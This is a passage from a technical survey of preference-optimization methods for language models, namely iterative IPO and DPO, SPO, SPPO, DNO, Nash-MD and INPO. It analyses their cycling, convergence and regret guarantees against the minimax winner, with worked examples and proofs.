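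Together, the results in the two columns show that a policy that starts near the uniform policy converges to it, but neither covers a policy that starts far away.

The gap widens as α approaches 1, because the guarantee adds the two effects as though they pushed in the same direction. Near the uniform policy, the cyclic push is at right angles to the deviation that the reference carries over, so their combined size is the hypotenuse of a right triangle, which is shorter than the sum of the other two sides. The guarantee also has to cover every policy, including those where a change in log-probability has a larger effect than near the uniform one.

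For K responses with unknown preferences, the updates are guaranteed to settle if α + ηλ(K − 1)/4 < 1. With four responses, a fixed reference and all pairs from the latest policy, this allows a step size of up to 4/3. With a million possible responses, the limit is about 0.000004, so each update would hardly change the model. Chen and colleagues give a less strict condition for sparse preferences. If each response ties with all but at most d others, d replaces K − 1. It is hard to say how large d would be for the responses a language model can write.

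A loop that settles doesn't necessarily settle on the minimax winner. If α is below 1, a resting point satisfies

π ∝ π_ref exp( (η/(1 − α)) P μ ),

so the base policy still has a pull on the result. When all pairs come from the latest policy, this is the regularized equilibrium that Nash-MD, Online IPO and INPO look for with a fixed reference policy. Only the ratio η/(1 − α) affects where the resting point lies, but stability depends on α and η separately.

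The A, B, C example shows the difference this makes when the starting policy is the base and all pairs come from the latest policy.

- With α = 0 and η = 1, the resting point is about (0.185, 0.471, 0.344). It is stable, but its exploitability is 0.13, barely better than the start.
- With α = 0 and η = 10, the resting point is about (0.275, 0.280, 0.445), and its exploitability is only 0.03. But it is unstable, and small deviations double every round.
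- With α = 0.9 and η = 1, the resting point is the same as with α = 0 and η = 10, but small deviations now shrink by about 8% per round.

Taking small steps with a reference that follows the model most of the way can keep the policy near the minimax winner, whereas large steps from a fixed reference would overshoot it. This works only while α stays below 1.

### Simulations on human ratings

Chen and colleagues tested the theory on less tidy preferences by building preference matrices from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated model responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They took four responses to each of 7,497 prompts. For every pair of responses, they picked one of the five attributes at random and used the logistic function to turn the difference in ratings into a preference probability. A one-point lead gave a probability of 73%, and a two-point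 lead gave 88%.

Of the resulting matrices, 118 contained a cycle and 4,924 were strongly transitive, meaning that the responses can be ranked so that preferences never weaken as two responses get further apart in the ranking. The study left out the remaining third, which fit neither description. It then ran the exact IPO update for 3,000 rounds on each matrix it kept, starting from the uniform policy and without training a language model.

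The random choice of attribute helped create the cycles. If helpfulness decided every pair, the ratings would rank the four responses and no cycle could arise. A cycle needs different attributes for different pairs, such as when one response wins on correctness, the next on brevity or length, and the third on coherence. A person comparing whole responses may also weigh different qualities in different pairs, but this procedure forces them to differ, so the 118 cycles in 7,497 (1.6%) are not an estimate of how often human preferences are cyclic. The matrices are more useful for testing whether the dynamics persist when a cycle is not perfectly even.

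On the cyclic matrices, raising α or the product ηλ made the response probabilities vary more, on average, late in the run. The amount of variation also differed widely between matrices, so settings that made one policy oscillate strongly could leave another almost constant.

We can check the formula directly against one of their examples. Three of its four responses form a cycle in which each is preferred to the next 73% of the time, and the fourth ties with one of them and loses to the other two. If we ignore the fourth response, the instability condition gives a threshold of about ηλ = 6.7 for α = 0.45. The simulated policy oscillated at α = 0.45 and ηλ = 8, which is above that threshold.

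Some runs were repeated with noisy preferences, with each probability estimated from five simulated comparisons and then held fixed. Convergence and oscillation both appeared again. In the strongly oscillating runs, two estimates of the same matrix could produce cycles with different timing and size, so averaging over runs hid much of the movement. Anyone who looks for cycles by averaging several training runs could therefore miss real oscillations that cancel out.

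In a parallel set of simulations with DPO, α had much less effect on the size of the oscillations. The product of step size and on-policy share mattered more.

### When preferences are consistent

With strongly transitive preferences, the policy doesn't cycle, but the same settings concentrate its probability on one response. Suppose there are only two responses, X and Y, and 60% of people prefer X. X's win rate exceeds Y's by 0.1 against any opponent, so with full refreshing, each round adds 0.1η to the log-odds of X, where η is the step size. If η is 1, a policy that starts at even odds favors X by about 22,000 to 1 after 100 rounds, so the 40% of people who prefer Y almost never see it.

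A partly fixed reference stops the growth. If the base policy is even and η = 1, the model settles at 73% X with α = 0.9 and at 52% X with α = 0. Raising η to 10 with α = 0.9 brings back odds of about 22,000 to 1 in favor of X.

Chen and colleagues prove the general version for strongly transitive matrices without ties between neighbouring rows, provided some of the pairs come from a fixed source that includes every response. With α = 1, the top response's probability converges to 1 and the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability, falls to zero. With α below 1, every response keeps some probability, but a large enough ηλ/(1 − α) brings the top response's probability arbitrarily close to 1. In the simulations on the 4,924 strongly transitive matrices, entropy likewise fell sharply towards zero as α or ηλ rose.

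Whether this concentration counts as a failure depends on the goal. Chen and colleagues consider it a failure, and more worrying for long-term deployment than the cycling. But in the two-response example, always answering X is the minimax winner, with an exploitability of zero. That suits a developer who wants a model that no opponent beats more than half the time, but the minimax winner is the wrong target for one who wants the model's answers to reflect the 60–40 split.

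Chen and colleagues also argue that a more diverse reference policy can't fundamentally prevent the collapse, because repeated rounds dilute its influence. Their update rule fully supports this only when α = 1, where the base policy drops out. For smaller α, the final log-odds between two responses equal their log-odds in the base policy plus η/(1 − α) times the difference in their win rates. A more diverse base still makes the final policy more diverse, although the win-rate term can outweigh this effect if it is large enough.

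The effect of on-policy sampling is less clear. For a single round of IPO, Chen and colleagues prove that drawing more pairs from higher-ranked responses can widen the gaps between good responses. Their conditions hold, for example, for a Bradley–Terry judge with a few clearly separated good responses and a very long tail of poor ones. This suggests that a model's outputs would concentrate faster as it improves. But when they varied λ separately in the simulations, a larger on-policy share slightly raised the final entropy.

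The long-tail case can't arise in matrices with only four responses, and in a small set, changing the opponent can widen or narrow the gaps. For example, if three responses have Bradley–Terry scores of 2, 1 and 0 and the opponent samples them uniformly, the top response's win rate is 20 percentage points above the middle one's and 41 above the bottom one's. If the opponent always gives the top response, the first gap grows to 23 points, but the second shrinks to 38.

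## SPO and SPPO, whose guarantee covers the average of all rounds

With full refreshing, iterative IPO spirals away from the minimax winner in the A, B, C example, but the average of all its policies approaches the minimax winner. Two methods with similar names build on this. SPO, from Swamy and colleagues, is a general recipe for training a policy against itself. SPPO, from *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024), is a loss function for language models. The two groups independently arrived at the multiplicative weights update.

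### Low regret protects the average

Regret is the gap between a learner's total payoff and that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. In self-play, the payoff in round t is the win rate of the policy π_t over its opponent, which is also π_t. This makes the regret over T rounds easy to work out:

1. A policy ties with itself, so the learner earns one half per round, or T/2 in total.
2. Always giving response i would have earned P(i ≻ π₁) + … + P(i ≻ π_T).
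3. A response's win rate against a mixture is the average of its win rates against the parts. The sum in step 2 therefore equals T · P(i ≻ π̄), where π̄ is the average iterate.
4. Subtracting the learner's total from that of the best response gives Reg(T) = T · (maxᵢ P(i ≻ π̄) − ½).

The expression in brackets is the exploitability of π̄, so the exploitability equals Reg(T)/T. It goes to zero if regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Algorithms with this property are called "no-regret".

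The guarantee allows every individual policy to lose heavily to some response, as long as no single response beats most of them. For example, if a model always answers A in the first round, B in the second and C in the third, response B scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 against them, which averages to one half.

### One learner in place of two

The traditional way to find an equilibrium is to train two no-regret learners against each other and average each one's policies. With language models, this means keeping two large models in memory, and such adversarial training is notoriously unstable. Swamy and colleagues prove by induction that one learner is enough:

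1. Start two learners from the same policy, with the same deterministic learning algorithm.
2. Suppose they still have the same policy in some round. Each response then has the same win rate for both, because they face the same opponent and the same judge.
3. Both therefore make the same update, so they also have the same policy in the next round.

The second learner is a copy of the first, so it doesn't need training. Step 2 relies on the antisymmetry of preferences, which means that swapping the two responses flips the sign of the payoff, defined as 2P − 1 on a scale from −1 to 1. The full proof also covers randomized algorithms.

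The resulting theorem states that the average is a 2Reg(T)/T-approximate minimax winner, with regret measured on the scale from −1 to 1. The factor of 2 comes from adding the regrets of two identical players.

Swamy and colleagues also prove a faster rate, of order 1/T, for multiplicative weights when one option beats each of the others by more than any of them beats another. Response D, which beats A, B and C 51% of the time, fails this condition because the margins within the cycle are much larger.

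### The rate for multiplicative weights

Multiplicative weights is a no-regret algorithm if the step size is small enough. The proof uses log Z from iterative IPO, which measures how far the policy drifts from the minimax winner in each round. The symbol m_t(i) denotes response i's win rate against π_t, minus one half.

1. The update gives log π_{t+1}(i) − log π_t(i) = η m_t(i) − log Z_t.
2. Adding up T rounds gives η Σ m_t(i) = log π_{T+1}(i) − log π₁(i) + Σ log Z_t.
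3. A probability is at most 1, so log π_{T+1}(i) is at most zero.
4. The margins average to zero under π_t and span a range of at most 1, so Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality, gives log Z_t ≤ η²/8.
5. Dividing by ηT shows that response i beats the average iterate by a margin of at most log(1/π₁(i))/(ηT) + η/8.

With K responses, a uniform start and a step size of √(8 log K/T), the two terms are equal, and

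exploitability of the average ≤ √(log K/(2T)).

For three responses, this bound falls to 0.01 after about 5,500 rounds. Halving the bound takes four times as many rounds, whatever the preference matrix. The step size η must shrink as the planned number of rounds grows, because a fixed η leaves the term η/8 in the bound however many rounds are run. Swamy and colleagues give a bound of 8H√(log|A|/T) for tasks with H successive decisions and |A| options at each, also on the scale from −1 to 1.

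Step 2 also explains how the average can converge while the policy spirals. Suppose the policy has circled the minimax winner once and returned close to its starting point. Then log π_{T+1}(i) − log π₁(i) is close to zero for every response, so every response's average margin is about the same small number, Σ log Z_t/(ηT), and the average iterate nearly ties with every response. The drift adds at most η/8 per round to the regret.

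The next table shows the exact update starting from (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) with a step size of 1. By the 36th policy, the model has circled the minimax winner about once.

| Policies so far | Latest policy (A, B, C) | Its exploitability | Average of all so far | Its exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.20, 0.50, 0.30) | 0.14 | (0.20, 0.50, 0.30) | 0.14 |
| 9 | (0.18, 0.18, 0.64) | 0.12 | (0.16, 0.35, 0.48) | 0.09 |
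| 18 | (0.55, 0.07, 0.38) | 0.09 | (0.26, 0.22, 0.52) | 0.07 |
| 27 | (0.59, 0.31, 0.10) | 0.20 | (0.39, 0.20, 0.41) | 0.04 |
| 36 | (0.11, 0.64, 0.24) | 0.22 | (0.37, 0.29, 0.34) | 0.01 |

The latest policy's KL distance from the minimax winner grows from 0.12 to 0.34 over the same period. The average does far better than its guaranteed bound, which is 0.17 after 36 policies for this start and step size.

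Swamy and colleagues saw similar behavior in a simulated four-legged robot. Their judge compared the robot's final positions on a plane. Each position lost to those up to 45 degrees further around the center, so no direction was best. The robot kept sweeping out full circles as training went on. Taken together, its final positions from all of training were spread around the circle, as a minimax winner's must be when the preferences are symmetric in this way.

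### Fictitious play

The average also converges in fictitious play, in which each new policy is the best reply to the average of all earlier policies. Brown introduced the method in 1951, and Robinson proved the same year that the average converges to the set of equilibria in every two-player zero-sum game (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026, *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*).

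*Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) works out the exact sequence of responses for rock-paper-scissors, which is the A, B, C cycle with every preference certain. The player gives A once, B three times, C five times, A seven times, B nine times and so on. The runs get longer because one more response changes a long history very little. After 900 rounds, the player has given A 280 times, B 300 times and C 320 times. That mixture has an exploitability of 0.011, while the latest policy has an exploitability of 0.5 because it always gives a single response.

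Multiplicative weights is a softened form of fictitious play. Combining all of its updates so far gives

π_{t+1}(i) ∝ π₁(i) exp(ηt · P(i ≻ π̄_t)),

where π̄_t is the average of the first t policies. Fictitious play gives all the probability to the response with the highest P(i ≻ π̄_t), whereas multiplicative weights spreads it out.

The softening greatly affects the worst-case rate. Karlin conjectured in 1959 that fictitious play's error shrinks at least as fast as t^(−1/2), where t is the number of rounds. In 2014, Daskalakis and Pan found a counterexample, but it relied on an adversary to break ties between best replies. Wang later disproved the conjecture without an adversary, using a ten-option game in which ties occur only in the first round. That game links three copies of rock-paper-scissors, which take turns and partly cancel each other's progress, so the error shrinks only as t^(−1/3).

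Abernethy and colleagues extended this to arbitrarily slow rates. For every whole number k ≥ 2, they construct a game with (k + 1)² − 5 options in which the exploitability shrinks as t^(−1/k). They checked the proof by computer in Lean. The games are antisymmetric, so rescaling the payoffs and adding one half turns each into a valid preference matrix. With k = 10, the game has 116 responses, and halving the exploitability takes roughly 1,000 times as many rounds.

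Karlin's rate does hold for some families of games, including weighted versions of rock-paper-scissors such as the A, B, C example, if both players start and break ties in the same way. In continuous time, the error shrinks as 1/t in every zero-sum game, a result that *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) credits to Harris. The slow rates therefore come from playing in discrete rounds.

Convergence to a set of equilibria also doesn't imply convergence to one of them. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) proves that in some games with many equilibria, the average keeps moving among them however the player breaks ties. But the proof requires one player's equilibria to use every option while the other player has a single equilibrium action. That can't happen in a preference game, because both players have the same equilibria.

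### SPPO's squared loss

To run multiplicative weights on a language model, a developer needs a loss whose minimum is the next policy. The exact update satisfies

log(π_{t+1}(y)/π_t(y)) = η P(y ≻ π_t) − log N_t,

where N_t is the normalizing constant that makes the new probabilities sum to one. Computing N_t exactly requires a sum over every possible response. DPO and IPO avoid this by comparing two responses, so that the constant cancels. Wu and colleagues instead fit each response separately and replace log N_t with η/2, which gives the loss

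L_SPPO = E ( log π(y)/π_t(y) − η (P(y ≻ π_t) − ½) )².

The expectation is over responses from the latest policy. A response should gain probability if it wins more than half the time and lose it if it wins less often than that.

A pairwise loss such as IPO's constrains each response's probability less than SPPO's loss does. Suppose one response beats another, and let a and b be the changes in the winner's and loser's log-probabilities, divided by η. IPO's loss is zero whenever a − b equals its target gap, even if both responses become less likely. SPPO's loss for the same pair, with the win treated as certain, is (a − ½)² + (b + ½)², which is zero only when a = ½ and b = −½, so that the winner becomes more likely and the loser less likely. Wu and colleagues think this difference matters most when there are few pairs per prompt.

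Approximating log N_t by η/2 amounts to ignoring log Z_t, since log N_t equals η/2 + log Z_t. This is harmless for small steps. At the starting policy (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), log Z_t is 0.0046 with η = 1. With η = 10, it is 0.48, and the target probabilities sum to about 1.6. The closest valid policy under the loss is then about (0.06, 0.28, 0.65), whereas the exact update gives (0.04, 0.21, 0.75).

Wu and colleagues justify η/2 by assuming that each preference is a coin toss and that the number of sampled responses goes to infinity. If the judge instead ranks all responses in a strict order, log N_t approaches η for large η. They suggest tuning the constant.

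The SPPO experiments used η = 1,000 and five sampled responses, which is far from the limit in the coin-toss argument. If the best of the five responses has a win rate of 0.7 and the others have lower win rates, log N_t computed over the sample is about 698, but the approximation gives 500.

SPPO's theorem assumes the true normalizing constant and an exact minimum in every round. With a step size proportional to 1/√T, the duality gap of the average policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. The proof is essentially the regret argument above. The loss SPPO uses in practice, with η/2, only approximates the theorem's loss.

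### Direct Nash Optimization

*Direct Nash Optimization* (DNO; Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reaches the same update with a pairwise loss. The loss resembles DPO's, but its target is the logistic function of the difference between the two responses' win rates against the latest policy, rather than the probability that one response beats the other.

At the starting policy, C and B have win rates of 0.64 and 0.46, so DNO's target for C over B is σ(0.18) ≈ 0.54, whereas DPO's would be 0.9. For A over C, DNO's target is σ(−0.25) ≈ 0.44, although the judge prefers A to C 80% of the time. DNO's targets can always be met together because they come from one number per response, its win rate. If the model meets them exactly, the result is the multiplicative weights update.

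The theoretical algorithm returns an equal mixture of all rounds, which Rosset and colleagues themselves call unrealistic to deploy. They offer a different reason to trust a single model. The exact new policy maximizes its win rate over π_t minus 1/η times its KL divergence from π_t, and staying at π_t would score exactly one half. Therefore

P(π_{t+1} ≻ π_t) ≥ ½ + (1/η) KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t).

Each round's policy beats the previous one by a margin that a developer can calculate. Rosset and colleagues call this monotonic improvement, but the improvement is only between consecutive rounds. In the table above, every policy beats its predecessor, yet the 27th beats the starting policy only 44% of the time.

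The version they trained is further from the theory. It samples several responses from the latest model, adds one written by GPT-4, and has GPT-4 rank them all. It then runs ordinary DPO on pairs with a large difference in rank, using the latest model as the reference. Rosset and colleagues argue that the soft targets matter less with such pairs. The loop is close to iterative DPO with full refreshing, and DPO's best-reply behavior can return if the updates are large. Training this way raised a 7-billion-parameter model's win rate against GPT-4-Turbo from 7% to 33% on a benchmark that corrects for response length.

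### A preference model that changes during training

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, extend SPPO to a judge that changes from round to round. Their preference model splits the log-odds of each comparison into a rating difference, s_T, and a cyclic part, s_C, much like the decomposition by Balduzzi and colleagues. Their method, DSPPO, starts with more weight on the ratings and gradually restores the cycles:

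s_t = (1 + λ/√t) s_T + (1 − λ/√t) s_C.

The average policy provably still approaches the minimax winner of the final preferences at a rate of 1/√T, as long as the average error in the log-odds also shrinks that fast. In the regret argument, a policy ties with itself under any judge, so only the other responses' win rates can be wrong. The logistic curve has a slope of at most ¼, so an error of ε in the log-odds changes a win rate by at most ε/4. The average policy's exploitability therefore rises by at most a quarter of the average error.

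In the main experiments, λ was 1, so the cyclic part had no weight in the first round. By round 3, the last in the main comparison, it still had only 42% of its full weight. With a 2-billion-parameter judge, DSPPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 44.75%, 1.75 points above SPPO with the same judge held fixed. The improvement may come from teaching preferences in a good order, but it provides little evidence about convergence in the full cyclic game.

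### What the experiments evaluate

These papers prove results about the average of all rounds but mostly evaluate a single model. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a related game in which a model learns to imitate expert answers while a reward function learns to distinguish the model's answers from the expert ones. Its theorem covers the averages of both players, but its algorithm returns the last policy, and the paper lists this mismatch among its limitations.

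| Method | Policy in the convergence theorem | Policy evaluated |
|---|---|---|
| SPO | average of all rounds | practical algorithm returns the best checkpoint on validation data |
| SPPO | average of all rounds | the model from each of three rounds |
| DNO | average of all rounds | practical algorithm returns the best checkpoint on validation data |
| DSPPO | average of all rounds | models from individual rounds |
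| Self-play imitation | average of all rounds | models from individual rounds |

The guarantee for the average doesn't extend to a single checkpoint, even the one that scores best on validation data. If the validation score is a win rate against one fixed model, the top checkpoint is the one that beats that model most often. In a cycle, another opponent may easily beat that checkpoint. A developer could instead pick the checkpoint with the highest worst-case win rate over many opponents, but every checkpoint on a spiral may be far from the minimax winner.

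Evaluating the average would not have made the theorems informative at this scale either. With Wu and colleagues' step size of 1,000, the term η/8 in the regret bound is 125, although exploitability can never exceed 0.5. Even a well-chosen step size needs many rounds if strong responses are rare at the start. If a group of equally strong responses has a total probability of 1% under the starting model, log 100 replaces log K in the regret bound. Guaranteeing that none of these responses beats the average by more than five percentage points then takes about 920 rounds. If the only strong response is one 200-token text, with a log-probability of about −1 per token, the same guarantee takes about 40,000 rounds.

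Starting from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, SPPO's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4-Turbo rose from 17.1% to 24.8%, 26.9% and then 28.5% over three rounds. Iterative DPO reached 23.8%, 24.2% and 22.3%, and iterative IPO 23.8%, 21.1% and 20.1%. These scores are useful as ordinary benchmarks, but GPT-4-Turbo was the opponent throughout, so they don't show whether later models would beat earlier ones. The declines are also hard to attribute to cycling, because the IPO models' responses became more than 60% longer between the first and third rounds.

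### What it would take to use the average

Serving the exact average means picking a random checkpoint for each prompt. This adds no computation to writing a response, but storage and hosting cost more because the server must keep every checkpoint ready. A 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per parameter takes up 14 gigabytes, so 36 checkpoints need about 500 gigabytes.

The chosen checkpoint has to generate the whole response. Averaging the checkpoints' next-token probabilities at every step produces a different policy, which can begin an answer in one checkpoint's style and finish it in another's.

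Distillation would replace the collection of checkpoints with one model, trained to imitate responses sampled from randomly chosen checkpoints. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the imitation loss is lowest when the new model matches the mixture of checkpoints exactly. Swamy and colleagues assume a set of policies that always contains a single policy equal to the mixture, but a network of fixed size may only approximate it.

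If the distilled model's probabilities differ from the mixture's by a total variation distance of δ (half the sum of the absolute differences), its win rate against any opponent changes by at most δ, so exploitability rises by at most δ. A small δ is hard to achieve when responses are long, because slight errors at each token add up.

Averaging the checkpoints' weights takes fewer resources but lacks this guarantee. In the simplest case, where the parameters are the log-probabilities of the responses, averaging them gives a geometric mean of the probabilities, not an arithmetic one. For example, an equal mixture of the checkpoints (0.72, 0.27, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.27, 0.72) is (0.365, 0.27, 0.365), with an exploitability of about 0.002. Averaging their parameters gives (0.19, 0.61, 0.19), with an exploitability of 0.19. B ends up with 61% of the probability, although neither checkpoint gave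 it more than 27%. In a deep network, the relationship between weights and probabilities is more complicated, so the effect has to be measured, as Munos and colleagues did with Nash-EMA, which trains against a running average of past weights.

### Turning the average into the last iterate

A trivial way to get a good last iterate is to run a no-regret algorithm for T − 1 rounds and output the average iterate in round T. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* that this technically works, but only for a stopping time chosen in advance. They want a guarantee for every round, so that training can stop at any time.

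Their reduction, called A2L, keeps the original algorithm running in the background and plays its average so far in every round. The difficulty is that the background algorithm needs to know how responses fare against its own latest policy π_t, which nobody plays. Win rates are linear in the opponent's policy, so it can recover them from two consecutive averages:

P(i ≻ π_t) = t · P(i ≻ π̄_t) − (t − 1) · P(i ≻ π̄_{t−1}).

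The background policy may still cycle, but the policy played is the average of the background policies, so it converges when that average does. Cai and colleagues apply the reduction to an optimistic version of multiplicative weights, which counts the latest payoffs twice. When each player observes exact payoffs for every option, they obtain a last-iterate error of order (log d)/T after T rounds, where d is the number of options.

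Sampled comparisons make the recovery much harder because the formula multiplies errors by the round number. At round 100, an error of one percentage point in the win rate against the average can become an error of 100 points in the estimate for π_t. For players who see only the payoffs of the options they try, Cai and colleagues add an estimation step. The error of this version shrinks roughly as T^(−1/5), so halving it takes about 32 times as many rounds. For language models, the reduction also does not solve the representation problem, because the network trained in each round would have to reproduce the average of all the background policies so far.

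## Nash-MD, Online IPO and INPO, which keep a fixed reference policy

Nash-MD, Online IPO and INPO change the game by penalizing both players for moving away from a fixed reference policy. The latest policy can then converge instead of cycling, without any averaging. However, it converges to the equilibrium of the changed game, so some opponents may beat it more than half the time in the original game.

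### The regularized game

When π plays against μ in the regularized game, the first player's payoff is

P_τ(π ≻ μ) = P(π ≻ μ) − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ KL(μ ‖ π_ref).

The second player receives one minus this amount, so each player's payoff falls with its own distance from the reference and rises with the other player's distance. τ sets the strength of the penalty and determines where the equilibrium lies. The step size η is chosen separately and determines how far each update moves.

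The game is still symmetric, so the minimax argument again gives a policy, π_τ, that scores at least one half against every opponent. This policy is the best reply to itself, which means that

π_τ(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(P(y ≻ π_τ)/τ).

Game theorists call this kind of equilibrium a quantal response equilibrium, as does *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026). Its players favour better options without always choosing the best one.

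Munos and colleagues prove that the regularized game has only one equilibrium. To see why, suppose that π and π′ both satisfied the formula above. Taking logarithms, subtracting one equation from the other and weighting the result by π − π′ gives

τ [ KL(π ‖ π′) + KL(π′ ‖ π) ] = Σᵢⱼ (π(i) − π′(i)) Pᵢⱼ (π(j) − π′(j)).

On the right side, Pᵢⱼ and Pⱼᵢ have the same weight and sum to one, so the judge's preferences cancel and the total is zero. The left side is zero only if π and π′ are the same policy.

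The same cancellation explains why the penalty pulls the policy inward. In the limit of very small steps, the policy moves according to

dπ(i)/dt = π(i) [ mᵢ − τ log(π(i)/π_ref(i)) + τ KL(π ‖ π_ref) ],

which is the replicator equation with two penalty terms. The KL distance from π_τ to the policy then changes at the rate −τ [ KL(π_τ ‖ π) + KL(π ‖ π_τ) ]. Cyclic preferences still turn the policy around the equilibrium, but they no longer keep it at a constant distance, because the penalty shortens the distance all the time. After time t, at most a fraction e^(−τt) of the original distance remains.

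### Nash-MD plays against a mixture

Applying mirror descent to the regularized game gives the update

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) π_ref(y)^(ητ) exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)).

With τ = 0, this is the multiplicative weights update. Nash-MD, which Munos and colleagues introduced, makes one change to it. Each round has two steps:

1. Form a geometric mixture of the latest policy and the reference, ρ_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) π_ref(y)^(ητ).
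2. Update from the mixture, with the mixture also serving as the opponent: π_{t+1}(y) ∝ ρ_t(y) exp(η P(y ≻ ρ_t)).

The table compares the two methods in the A, B, C example, with the starting policy (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) as the reference. The latest policy is the minimax winner. With τ = 0.1 and η = 5, the mixture weights the latest policy and the reference equally.

| | Mirror descent | Nash-MD |
|---|---|---|
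| Update starts from | ρ_t | ρ_t |
| Opponent | π_t | ρ_t |
| Scores of A, B and C | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.45, 0.47, 0.57 |
| Next policy | (0.28, 0.38, 0.34) | (0.21, 0.33, 0.47) |

Every response ties with the minimax winner, so under mirror descent only the reference moves the policy. Nash-MD's mixture answers B 38% of the time instead of 27%. This makes C a stronger reply, so Nash-MD also moves the policy towards C.

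Munos and colleagues prove that, with a step size of η_t = 2/(τ(t + 2)), the latest policy satisfies

KL(π_τ ‖ π_T) ≤ 8/(τ²(T + 1)).

The proof follows the distance to π_τ through one round:

1. Mixing in the reference changes the distance to at most (1 − ητ) KL(π_τ ‖ π_t) + ητ [ KL(π_τ ‖ π_ref) − KL(ρ_t ‖ π_ref) ].
2. The multiplicative step then adds at most −η [ P(π_τ ≻ ρ_t) − ½ ] + 2η².
3. The penalty terms from step 1 and the win rate from step 2 combine into −η [ P_τ(π_τ ≻ ρ_t) − ½ ]. This is never positive, because π_τ scores at least one half in the regularized game.
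4. What remains is KL(π_τ ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ) KL(π_τ ‖ π_t) + 2η², and the shrinking step size turns this into the bound.

The constant in the 2η² term is larger than necessary. Hoeffding's lemma, which gave the regret bound for multiplicative weights, reduces the term to η²/8 and makes the final bound 16 times smaller.

Step 3 works because the win rate is measured against ρ_t and the penalty is also for moving away from ρ_t. In ordinary mirror descent, the win rate would be measured against π_t instead, and the two terms would not combine. Munos and colleagues contrast the Nash-MD bound, which doesn't depend on the smallest probability that the reference gives to any response, with a guarantee for mirror descent whose convergence rate does. For long texts, that probability is so small that the mirror descent guarantee has little practical value.

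Nash-MD needs a shrinking step size η to converge to π_τ. If η stays fixed, the inequality in step 4 only guarantees that the distance to π_τ falls to about 2η/τ, and the policy settles at a different point. Mirror descent has π_τ as a fixed point at every step size, although it may not converge to it.

### Online IPO and IPO-MD

Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, found that a small change to IPO also leads to the regularized equilibrium. Their method, Online IPO, keeps the IPO loss and the fixed reference but samples both responses in each pair from the latest policy. The gradient leaves out the policy's effect on which pairs are sampled.

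They prove two propositions. The first is that the loss is stationary exactly at the regularized equilibrium, π_τ. For a fixed opponent μ and KL coefficient τ, IPO's minimizer is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(P(y ≻ μ)/τ). The policy stops changing only if this minimizer equals μ, and π_τ is the policy that meets this condition.

The second proposition concerns the path to that point. The expected gradient of the Online IPO loss has the same direction as self-play, in which a policy climbs the gradient of its own payoff in the regularized game against a frozen copy of itself. Writing ℓ(y) for log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), the argument goes as follows:

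1. For a pair y and y′ that the judge ranks y first with probability p, the gradient of the squared error is 2 [ ℓ(y) − ℓ(y′) − (2p − 1)/(2τ) ] times ∇log π(y) − ∇log π(y′).
2. The two responses come from the same policy, so swapping their names changes nothing on average, and both halves of the gradient contribute equally.
3. Averaging over y′ replaces p with y's win rate over the latest policy. Terms that don't depend on y drop out, because the average of ∇log π(y) is zero.
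4. Up to a positive constant, what remains is minus the average of ∇log π(y) [ P(y ≻ π) − τ ℓ(y) ]. Descending this gradient is the self-play update.

A developer can therefore train a model to play the regularized game with an ordinary pairwise loss. The two methods agree only on average, and Online IPO's estimates may be less noisy because it learns from both responses in each pair.

The equivalence doesn't hold for DPO, even with two responses. If the judge prefers X to Y with probability p, Online IPO's resting point adds (p − ½)/τ to the log-odds of X, while online DPO's adds log(p/(1 − p))/τ. These amounts are equal only at p = ½. At p = 0.9 they are 0.4/τ and 2.2/τ.

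Neither proposition guarantees that training reaches the equilibrium. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* that it is unclear how well policy-gradient training minimizes the Online IPO objective.

IPO-MD combines the IPO loss with Nash-MD's opponent, the geometric mixture π^(1−β) π_ref^β, where β is fixed between 0 and 1. It samples both responses in each comparison from this mixture. Setting β = 0 gives Online IPO, while setting β = 1 trains the policy on comparisons between responses from the reference. Calandriello and colleagues prove that IPO-MD has the same resting points as the neural-network version of Nash-MD with the same β, although the two methods' gradients differ during training.

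They also prove that at such a point the mixture, not the trained policy, is the equilibrium of a regularized game whose penalty, τ/(1 − β), is stronger than the one in the loss. In the A, B, C example with τ = 0.1 and β = ½, the mixture converges to about (0.22, 0.33, 0.45), the equilibrium for τ = 0.2. The trained policy converges to (0.205, 0.196, 0.599), and A beats it 60% of the time. With β = 0, no response beats the final policy more than 53% of the time.

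This overshoot arises because the policy learns to beat an opponent that still resembles the reference. The overshoot is smaller at the β values Calandriello and colleagues used, 0.125 and 0.25. Munos and colleagues suggest letting β shrink to zero, as in their theorem, but leave this for future work.

Sampling from the mixture involves a further approximation. A model generates one token at a time, so both groups average the two models' logits (the scores that determine next-token probabilities) at each token. The result differs from the mixture over whole responses, because rescaling the probabilities at every token doesn't account for how far the two models agree about later tokens.

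### INPO and the length of a step

INPO, from Zhang and colleagues, avoids the mixture by sampling its pairs from the latest policy. Its loss is

L_INPO = E ( log π(w)/π(l) − ητ log π_ref(w)/π_ref(l) − (1 − ητ) log π_t(w)/π_t(l) − η/2 )².

This is the IPO loss with ρ_t as the reference policy and π_t as the opponent. Its exact minimizer is the mirror descent update for the regularized game. Like IPO, this loss needs only a winning and a losing response, whereas SPPO must estimate each response's win rate.

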